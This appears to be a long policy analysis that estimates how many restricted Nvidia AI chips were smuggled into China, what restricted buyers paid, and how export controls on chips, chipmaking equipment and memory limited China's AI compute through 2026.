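Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion route because indictments contain specific quantities. A weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other route, would therefore be below their midpoint of 615,000. The published figure is higher because Epoch AI averages the individual draws rather than the medians.

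A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that each route allowed three equally likely totals: 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Each route's median is 500,000. Now take one draw from each route, average them, and do this for all nine possible pairs:

- 300,000 once
- 400,000 twice
- 500,000 once
- 650,000 twice
- 750,000 twice
- 1 million once

The median of the nine averages is 650,000, although both routes had a median of 500,000. The high value is further from the middle than the low one, so it pulls the average up more than the low value pulls it down. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer. Each route had a one in three chance of giving 1 million, but the average has only a one in nine chance of reaching it.

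This is why Epoch AI's combined interval starts at 290,000, while the intervals from the two separate routes start at 180,000 and 230,000. The narrowing is reasonable if the errors in the two routes are unrelated, but less so if the routes share sources or assumptions. Epoch AI says that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, which fits the combined interval but is a stronger claim than either route supports alone.

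### Comparison with other estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had thought there was about an even chance that the 2024 total would exceed 12,500. Reporting over the next year and a half led them to raise their central estimate more than tenfold.

Besides small dealers, their model includes cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that buy chips openly and send some on to China. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that this cloud channel operated on a large scale alongside the dealers in 2024. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations, if true, both fit this description quite well, so the channel probably deserved more weight, at least for 2025.

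Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Among listings that stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. If every listing had the average stock for its type, sellers were offering 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist treat this as evidence that a market exists rather than as a measure of its size, because some listings were probably fake.

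*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that smugglers had brought in a total of 452,000 H100e. It adds the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting every one as an H100, to 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025. The ends of its stated range, 193,500 and 1,345,000, are the sums of the two years' low ends and high ends. This makes the range too wide for a 90% interval, unless the errors in the two years are correlated.

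Epoch AI's comparison of the medians shows that the three analyses agree better on chips than on compute:

| Quantity | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Epoch AI higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 24% |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 30% |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 | 54% |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | 54% |

The gap widens because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer chips. For 2024, it assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model, which includes more A100s at 0.32 H100e each. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells, which count for more than two H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting on the B200 both support the newer mix for 2025. There is less evidence for 2024.

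The three estimates of chip counts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI takes its seller count and volumes for 2024 from the CNAS model, which relies on a few newspaper investigations from the summer of that year. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both raised their estimates for 2025 because of the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for comments on its study. If the 2024 newspaper reports misrepresented the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

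ChinaTalk acknowledges that its estimate is unstable. Its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, after a single indictment in the Supermicro case became public.

### The weight of two cases

The allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's case table. The simplified calculation from earlier, with the detection rate held at 25%, shows how the result would change if either allegation turned out differently.

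| Assumption | Credited H100e | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of Supermicro, half of Megaspeed | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips reached China | 109,000 | 430,000 |
| All 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips reached China | 197,000 | 790,000 |
| Only $510 million worth of Supermicro servers reached China | 91,000 | 370,000 |

The evidence on Megaspeed has become more confusing since April. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, and two of those operators denied having Megaspeed's servers. An audit by the company that sold the chips is not the best evidence, especially when that company has a legal interest in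 the result.

Other investigators may settle the matter. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking customs records for re-exports and has stressed that its visits to data centers do not clear any company, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The customs records may contain little about shipments before July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits.

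The newer evidence on Supermicro supports the upper half of Epoch AI's range. Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A little-known company could hardly have installed that much unnoticed, so most of the servers must have gone elsewhere.

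Another weakness is that the estimate applies one detection rate to every case. At a rate of 25%, the 150,000 credited H100e imply another 450,000 undetected, more than three times the size of the whole Supermicro case. Investigators are probably more likely to detect a scheme of that size than a merchant with 60 chips. If they detected 60% of the compute in large schemes and 10% in small ones, the same evidence would imply a total of about 455,000 H100e instead of 600,000.

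Some chips also appear in both of Epoch AI's routes. Five brokers and couriers are in both lists, but they account for only about 9,200 H100e. A larger overlap is possible between the Supermicro servers and the $1 billion worth of chips that dealers sold during the H20 ban. Overlap does not directly inflate the final figure, because Epoch AI averages the two routes instead of adding them. But it makes their agreement weaker evidence about the chips that neither route counted.

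### A check from trade records

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, tests for smuggling by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records, so it doesn't depend on indictments or dealers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

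Smuggling would produce a gap like this $3.2 billion one. A smuggler has reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia, but the importer can declare them correctly in China, where importing them is legal. At about $31,000 per chip, the price the buyer in the Supermicro case paid, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips.

Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a free-trade zone or the exporting country assigns them to a different destination. Some of the servers may also have contained ordinary processors. Even so, paperwork alone can't easily explain why one country recorded more than six times as much as the other.

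The check covers only the route through Malaysia. It may include Megaspeed's missing chips, which would have left from Malaysia and which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, but the Supermicro servers allegedly went to a buyer in Thailand. If most of the gap is smuggling and the two flows are separate, adding the 100,000 chips through Malaysia to the 40,000 to 80,000 from the Supermicro scheme gives 140,000 to 180,000 chips, before any allowance for undetected cases. Totals far below Epoch AI's interval are therefore hard to believe, but this sum does little to rule out high totals.

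### What the 2026 evidence adds

No comparable estimate for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. Epoch AI thought in April that smuggling could rise or fall, because prosecutors had disrupted several large operations and the US government was allowing H200 sales, but few licensed chips were arriving. If smuggling continued at its estimated 2025 rate, another 480,000 H100e would enter China in 2026. There is no direct evidence for or against that figure.

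Most of the cases that became public in 2026 concern earlier shipments. The servers in the EarthMade case in Los Angeles shipped in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. If every server in the two cases held eight chips and reached China, they would add roughly 16,000 chips to the 157,000 already in the table.

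The Information reported a much larger figure. Two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought itself. Some may also have been in Supermicro servers, since prosecutors now connect the two cases.

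If the claim is true and the shipments date from before 2026, these chips and the 80,000 in the Supermicro case would total as many as 320,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips, so either investigators have now found more than two thirds of the smuggled chips or the true total is well above the median. Epoch AI had already allowed for undiscovered schemes, and discovering one should raise the detection rate as well as the number of known chips. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 240,000 chips to the 157,000 in the case table and divide by 25% again, which would give about 1.6 million. The claim rests on two anonymous sources, so for now it is little more than a reason to take the upper half of the interval more seriously.

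Most evidence about shipments in 2026 concerns ones that failed. In June, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units at Kuala Lumpur airport, declared as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). In October, the authorities announced that they had intercepted another shipment, declared as electric components and worth $12.2 million (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). Epoch AI's method would exclude both shipments because the chips never arrived, but they show that smugglers were still using Malaysia a year after it introduced export permits.

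Restricted chips also keep turning up in China. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said at the end of November that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

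C4ADS also searched trade records for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. The Supermicro group allegedly moved 38 times that value in about three weeks. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade because it included only chips named explicitly in the documents. This kind of search misses chips that smugglers declare as "computer components", but there may be no better source than trade records for most of the chips smuggled in 2026 until someone is arrested.

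## What restricted buyers paid

Smuggled chips cost more in China than the same chips cost elsewhere, and the difference works like a tax on buyers that US law excludes. Its rate is the markup:

Markup = price in China ÷ price outside China − 1

A restricted buyer gets 1 ÷ (1 + markup) as much hardware as an unrestricted buyer with the same budget. A 25% markup leaves it with 80% as much, and a 400% markup leaves it with 20%. The markup goes to smugglers and brokers, and has to cover their costs and risks as well as their profit.

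### Two early deals

Epoch AI's table of cases from 2024 and 2025 gives both an original value and a resale price for two deals. The broker called Mike sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Leslie Zhou's roughly 2,000 chips were worth about $50 million and sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%.

The buyers paid almost the same price per chip, about $48,000 in Mike's deal and $51,500 in Zhou's. William's order for the appliance maker was $120 million for 2,400 chips, or $50,000 each. Mike's and Zhou's markups differ mainly because the original values of their chips differ, at $37,500 per chip for Mike and $25,000 for Zhou. Epoch AI values two other batches of H100s at $25,000 per chip, so the $50 million original value of Zhou's chips may be an estimate rather than the invoiced price. If both sellers had paid $30,000 per chip, their markups would have been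 about 60% and 72%, which fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

### Blackwell servers in 2026

Most of the later prices are for servers with eight B300s, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia began shipping in September 2025. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, report that such a server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million by April 2026. Chinese traders interviewed by the Financial Times put the price above 8 million yuan by June, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

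| Date | Price in China | Price outside China | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $590,000 | About $500,000 | 17% |
| April 2026 | About $1.02 million | About $550,000 | 86% |
| June 2026 | Over $1.1 million | About $400,000 | At least 175% |
| October 2026 | About $2.8 million | About $600,000 | 367% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Roughly $570,000 to $680,000 | Up to 400–500% |

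The June markup is uncertain because reported US prices differ. The Financial Times used $400,000, but Reuters' sources had given $550,000 two months earlier, which would make the markup about 100%.

Several headlines in November misdescribed the $2.8 million. Udinmwen's article calls it a "markup", and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, treats it as the price of a rack. 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *媒體：英偉達要求數據中心客戶減少對華業務* (2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of the original Financial Times report, gives $2.8 million as the full price in China of a "rack-scale" set of B300s that sold for about $600,000 internationally. The markup was therefore about $2.2 million.

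The word "rack" is probably wrong too. The supposed international price of $600,000 is about right for an eight-chip server, but Megaspeed paid more than five times that, $3.2 million, for each of its 72-chip racks. If "rack" meant an eight-chip server, one smuggled B300 cost $350,000.

The November figure comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which puts Chinese prices at five to six times US prices. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report of $3 million per server. But resellers in Shenzhen also said B300 servers had sold out and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Some of the highest prices may therefore be quotes for servers the seller could not deliver.

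### What moves the markup

A smuggler has to recover the cost of the servers that officials seize from the sale of those that arrive:

Break-even price = (purchase price + smuggling costs) ÷ share of servers that arrive

In the Keelung case, Taiwanese customs stopped 43% of the servers. A smuggler who expected to lose that share and had no other costs would break even at about $1.05 million per delivered server ($600,000 ÷ 0.57). Seizures alone would explain a price of $2.8 million only if the smuggler lost 79% of the servers. The rest of the October markup presumably paid people for risking prison, covered middlemen's fees and gave sellers a large profit from scarcity.

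New export rules and arrests raise the markup by making smuggling riskier or removing suppliers. New models can raise it for the latest chips, which buyers compete for while supplies are short, and lower it for older chips, which lose some of their appeal. The prospect of looser rules can also lower the markup. 方 reports that President Trump has said Blackwell sales to China might become possible in two or three years, once newer hardware is out. A buyer who believes this has less reason to pay five times the US price today for a server that it could buy legally later.

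Licensed or Chinese-made chips should also lower the markup, if buyers can get enough of them. The planned price of a licensed H200 was about $27,000. A B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's processing speed, so at October's price a smuggled one cost $140,000 per H100e. A company with a licensed allotment could buy compute for about a fifth of what others paid smugglers, or a quarter if it also paid the 25% tariff.

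These licensed sales were too small to meet demand. 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that Colette Kress said in August that H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was $89 billion that quarter. That is less than $890 million, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. The price of smuggled B300s more than doubled between June and October, as the first sizeable batches of licensed H200s arrived.

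Chinese chips may do more to lower the markup in 2027. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their hardware budgets for that year to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited by 方.

### The H20 ban and the arrests of 2026

The H20 ban of April 2025 increased smuggling, but its effect on prices is unknown. 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that $1 billion worth of chips entered China after the ban but gives no comparable prices from before it. Dividing that total by Epoch AI's estimate of 24,000 chips gives an average of about $42,000 each. Some companies were advertising B300s that Nvidia had not yet shipped, so they seem to have expected no trouble getting them. If the ban raised markups, the increase had mostly disappeared by late 2025, at least for the B300.

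Prices rose after the enforcement actions of 2026. Pan and colleagues' sources said the B300's price had been climbing since early in the year, then rose sharply as the black market came under pressure. The sources linked the shortage to the March prosecution of Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price rose 75% in China but only 10% in the US, so worldwide demand for the chip explains little of the increase in China.

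Demand within China was also growing quickly at the time. Morgan Stanley found that use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen as much as six- or sevenfold in February and March compared with December. Uncertainty over the H200 also pushed buyers towards smuggled chips.

A100 prices help separate these causes, because the A100 is an old chip and not the kind that the Supermicro group allegedly specialised in. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that A100 servers roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and June 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Some companies were modifying gaming cards to run AI models. The arrests may have raised A100 prices by forcing buyers to settle for older hardware, but Chinese customs were also holding up legally approved chips. Enforcement probably caused a large part of the rise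 in B300 prices, but these figures don't show how large.

The biggest increase, from $1.1 million to $2.8 million, came between June and October. It followed BIS's guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries, overlapped with new prosecutions in Taiwan and California, and preceded the November rule on remote access. Later prices have been 7% to 21% above October's, but different traders' quotes might vary that much on the same day.

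### Why a low markup is ambiguous

A low markup can mean that controls are weak and smugglers are bringing in plenty of chips, or that few people want them. The number of chips sold helps to tell these apart, because sales are high in the first case and low in the second.

Controls seem to have been weak in late 2025. The B300's markup was about 17%, lower than in either of the early deals, even though Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. Large suppliers may have driven the markup down. The markup comparison uses only a few prices, for different chips, so it is weak evidence at best. In July 2025, black-market demand seemed to weaken when the US government promised to allow H20 sales again, so a fall in prices that month would have been little evidence of how well the controls were enforced.

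A high markup is also ambiguous, because it could come from effective enforcement or from Beijing's limits on licensed imports, which leave Chinese companies with fewer alternatives. The markup does not measure the effect of purchases that never happened. If a company wants 20,000 B300s and smugglers can supply only 400, the price of those 400 does not include what the company loses by going without the other 19,600.

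### Costs that the price leaves out

A buyer may wait weeks for a smuggled shipment or receive a different model from the one it wanted. Licensed buyers waited too. Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, but the first sizeable deliveries came in August 2026.

One vendor's orders in 2024 were usually for 200 or 300 chips. At that size, a company would have to make at least 34 purchases, perhaps from many sellers, to assemble 10,000 chips.

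A restricted buyer who builds a large cluster with chips from several sellers may end up with servers of different makes and ages. A training job usually runs at the pace of its slowest part, and engineers have to get all the machines working on one fast network. Nvidia told Reuters that for large, complex systems "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in discouraging buyers of diverted chips, but its claim is more convincing for 72-chip racks than for single servers, because racks need liquid cooling and specialist installation.

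*No warranty or support.* Nvidia does not service smuggled systems. Independent shops in China do some of the repairs, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes technicians salvaging components from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. Data centers replaced about 0.45% of the A100s and H100s mentioned earlier each year. At that rate, a buyer with 400 chips would lose about two a year. Each failure could also idle the other seven chips in its server until someone repaired the server.

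Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. They can rent it from an owner less exposed to sanctions, which will presumably charge for taking on the legal risk.

If customs officers seize a shipment, the buyer will lose time and may lose its deposit. When buyers pay only on delivery, the smuggler bears the risk of losing money and charges more to cover it.

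### Renting instead

Companies that rented servers abroad avoided most of these problems. The provider installed and repaired the servers, and Nvidia supported them. A tenant could start quickly if the provider had spare capacity, but otherwise had to wait for construction. In July 2025, for example, Megaspeed ordered racks, probably for Alibaba, with delivery agreed for the end of February 2026.

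No hourly rate paid by a Chinese tenant abroad seems to be public, but Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle gives a rough price. The lease was $7 billion for 100,000 chips over five years, which is $14,000 per chip per year, or $1.60 an hour. The chips were probably not B300s, because a B300 costs about $75,000 as part of a server, or $15,000 a year over five years. If they had been, Oracle would not have recovered even the cost of the hardware.

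Little evidence suggests that Chinese tenants paid more because they were Chinese. A Singaporean group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, so providers had good reason to compete for Chinese ones.

Companies could also rent restricted chips inside China. Pan and colleagues report rents as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract in April 2026. This was probably for an eight-chip B300 server, in which case the rent would be about $4.76 per chip-hour.

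The weakness of renting abroad was that a tenant could lose access to its chips because of a decision by the provider, Nvidia or the US government. Stan notes that Nvidia's instruction to limit Chinese business applied only to new contracts, but from February 2027 the November rule also covers existing leases.

The rule pushed rents up in China and down in the United States. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China have risen nearly 10% since mid-November, while the US rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian operators were looking for American customers for their capacity. A tax on one group of buyers would likewise raise the price for that group and lower it for everyone else, although 方 attributes the American decline to ample supply.

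Sellers have also offered thousands of B300s for resale, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Two people told CNBC that these chips had been meant for data centers with Chinese customers. The chips are now tempting to smugglers, who could buy a server for around $600,000 and ask $3 million for it in Shenzhen.

### The cost of 1,000 H100e for a year

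The following example compares an unrestricted buyer, a buyer of smuggled chips in China and a Chinese tenant abroad, using prices from October 2026. It makes these assumptions:

- Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, so 1,000 H100e is 400 chips, or 50 servers.
- A server costs $600,000 outside China and $2.8 million smuggled.
- Owners use their servers for four years, after which the servers are worth nothing. Interest is ignored.
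- Each owner spends $2 million a year on electricity, space, networking and staff. Electricity accounts for about $0.9 million of this if each server and its cooling draw 20 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- The buyer of smuggled servers gets two spares because Nvidia will not repair them.
- The tenant pays the US market rate of $7.72 per chip-hour all year, with everything included.

The annual costs are:

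Unrestricted buyer = 50 × $600,000 ÷ 4 + $2 million = $9.5 million

Buyer of smuggled chips = 52 × $2.8 million ÷ 4 + $2 million = $38.4 million

Tenant abroad = 400 × 8,760 hours × $7.72 ≈ $27.1 million

The buyer of smuggled chips pays about four times as much as the unrestricted buyer and needs $145.6 million up front instead of $30 million. At late 2025 prices, the same calculation gives $9.6 million for the buyer of smuggled chips and $8.3 million for the unrestricted buyer, a difference of 16%. If the servers last two years instead of four, the October costs rise to $74.8 million and $17 million.

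An American company renting at the same hourly rate would also pay $27.1 million, so export controls don't explain the tenant's higher cost. Long leases are usually cheaper. If the chips in Tencent's cancelled lease were H100s, 1,000 H100e at that lease's price would cost $14 million a year, a little over a third of the cost of smuggled chips.

Since 19 November 2026, a Chinese tenant may not be able to get either price. Reuters gives the B300's speed as 14 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, which makes its TPP 56,000. The 400 chips have a combined TPP of 22.4 million, nearly twice the level at which supplying a data center for Chinese tenants requires a licence. The tenant could stay below the threshold by renting 200 chips from each of two unconnected data centers, if neither had other large Chinese customers. It would still need two providers willing to risk their future supply of chips for such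 a small tenant.

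## Whether the controls limited China's compute and AI models

The controls affected the biggest buyers more than the markup on smuggled chips suggests, because those buyers often couldn't get as many chips as they wanted at any price. To match the largest American data center, a Chinese company would have needed about 57,000 smuggled B300 servers, more than any smuggler could supply.

### China's compute at the end of 2025

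The estimate that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 also gives a rough idea of China's total. Epoch AI says that amount was about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, so:

China's compute ≈ 660,000 × 3 ≈ 2 million H100e

World compute ≈ 660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100e

China's share ≈ 2 ÷ 22 ≈ 9%

Other figures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of 1 million H100e as about 5% of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100e out of 22 million, not counting smuggled chips. Adding those chips gives 1.8 million, or 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute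 sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. This estimate is the most useful check, because the others share much of the same sales data.

The 1.1 million H100e that China bought legally or made itself included H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100e. Most of the rest probably came from Huawei. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs alone come to roughly 690,000 H100e.

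| Source | H100e in China at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| H20s | 220,000 |
| Huawei's chips and other legal purchases | About 900,000 |
| Total | About 1.8 million |

The last row is a little below the 2 million from the first calculation because the shares are rounded. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate much more than rounding does. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, China had between 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100e, or 6% to 12% of the world's compute. Even 12% is below China's share of the world economy, about a sixth.

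### What 2026 added

No complete estimate for 2026 exists yet, but a rough one is possible:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025 | About 2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Licensed H200s that reached the mainland | Under 100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Unknown (480,000 at the 2025 rate) |
| Total in China | 3 to 3.5 million |
| Rented abroad | About 1 million |

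The figure for rented chips comes from the Russian technology site ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. If the figure is right, Chinese companies had access to more compute in foreign data centers than Huawei produced all year. In the same forecast, foreign rentals grow to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. The forecast came out in October, before BIS began requiring licences to supply data centers with large Chinese tenants, and now looks too high.

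China's total AI compute grew by 50% to 75% in 2026, while the world's at least doubled. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, slightly more than the whole world had when the year began. Those chips alone would bring the world total to 45 million H100e, and chips in China would make up 7% to 8% of it. Including rented chips, Chinese companies could use 9% to 10% of the total.

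The world total used for these shares excludes new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and China's total excludes those from Cambricon and other smaller Chinese designers. China's total also excludes the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered and the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong. Part of China's shortage comes from Beijing's choice not to let those H200s in. If it did, and Nvidia agreed to sell them, China would gain about two thirds as much compute as Huawei made in 2026.

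### Why Huawei can't make more

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Early in the year, CNAS expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, less than half of Epoch's estimate. By Epoch's estimate, the H200s and AMD chips that BIS approved roughly equal Huawei's output for the year.

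Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory both hold Huawei back. The equipment controls limit SMIC, the foundry Huawei depends on. Leading foundries print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC uses an older generation of machines and has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030.

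Defects also limit chip size, because a larger die is more likely to contain one. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. Huawei used smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100 and fewer than the 910C. A B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers.

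The more urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another and placing the stack beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. That was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's output shows how little of it uses Chinese HBM:

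| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips have no HBM, and another third use foreign HBM that Huawei can't count on getting again. Even the 240,000 figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships.

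The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the silicon wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would raise that share to only about 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

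H100-equivalents measure processing speed, so they understate how well Huawei's chips do some work. When a company runs a finished model, memory speed often matters more. Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same memory speed per dollar at the prices Epoch AI assumes, which are about $20,000 and $40,000. Huawei also links more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does. However, Huawei's software makes it harder for engineers to get the full speed out of an Ascend than out of an Nvidia chip, so H100-equivalents can also overstate Huawei's performance.

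The controls on AI chips would achieve much less without the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. If SMIC had EUV machines and Huawei could buy HBM freely, a ban on Nvidia's chips would mostly move Chinese orders to Huawei.

### Some chips or a frontier-scale cluster

Whether a Chinese company could get enough compute depended on how much it needed in one place. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run a copy.

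| Amount | Who in China could get it | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred chips | Universities and small companies | Smuggled chips, rented servers |
| 2,000 to 20,000 chips | Large companies and well-funded start-ups | Leases abroad, licensed H200s, old stockpiles |
| About 100,000 chips | Huawei and perhaps a few others | Chinese chips |
| 1 million H100e | Nobody | None |

One of the largest known Chinese sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its compute from satellite images. Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the building can supply. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus held about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent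 to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it.

The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100e of compute, about 14 times as much as Horinger and more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025. Matching it with smuggled B300s would take about 450,000 chips, almost as many as smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. At October's price, that many B300s would cost nearly $160 billion.

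Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the campus so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, including the buildings. The smuggled B300s compared earlier cost $140,000 per H100e for the servers alone. A company that can get enough Ascends and make them work therefore has a cheaper option than the black market. However, Epoch AI projects that the campus will grow slowly, reaching only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

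DeepSeek has a similar plan. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100 each, these would provide about 80,000 H100e, the same as Horinger, and cost about $3.2 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price. They would also use up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving few for anyone else who wants a cluster that large.

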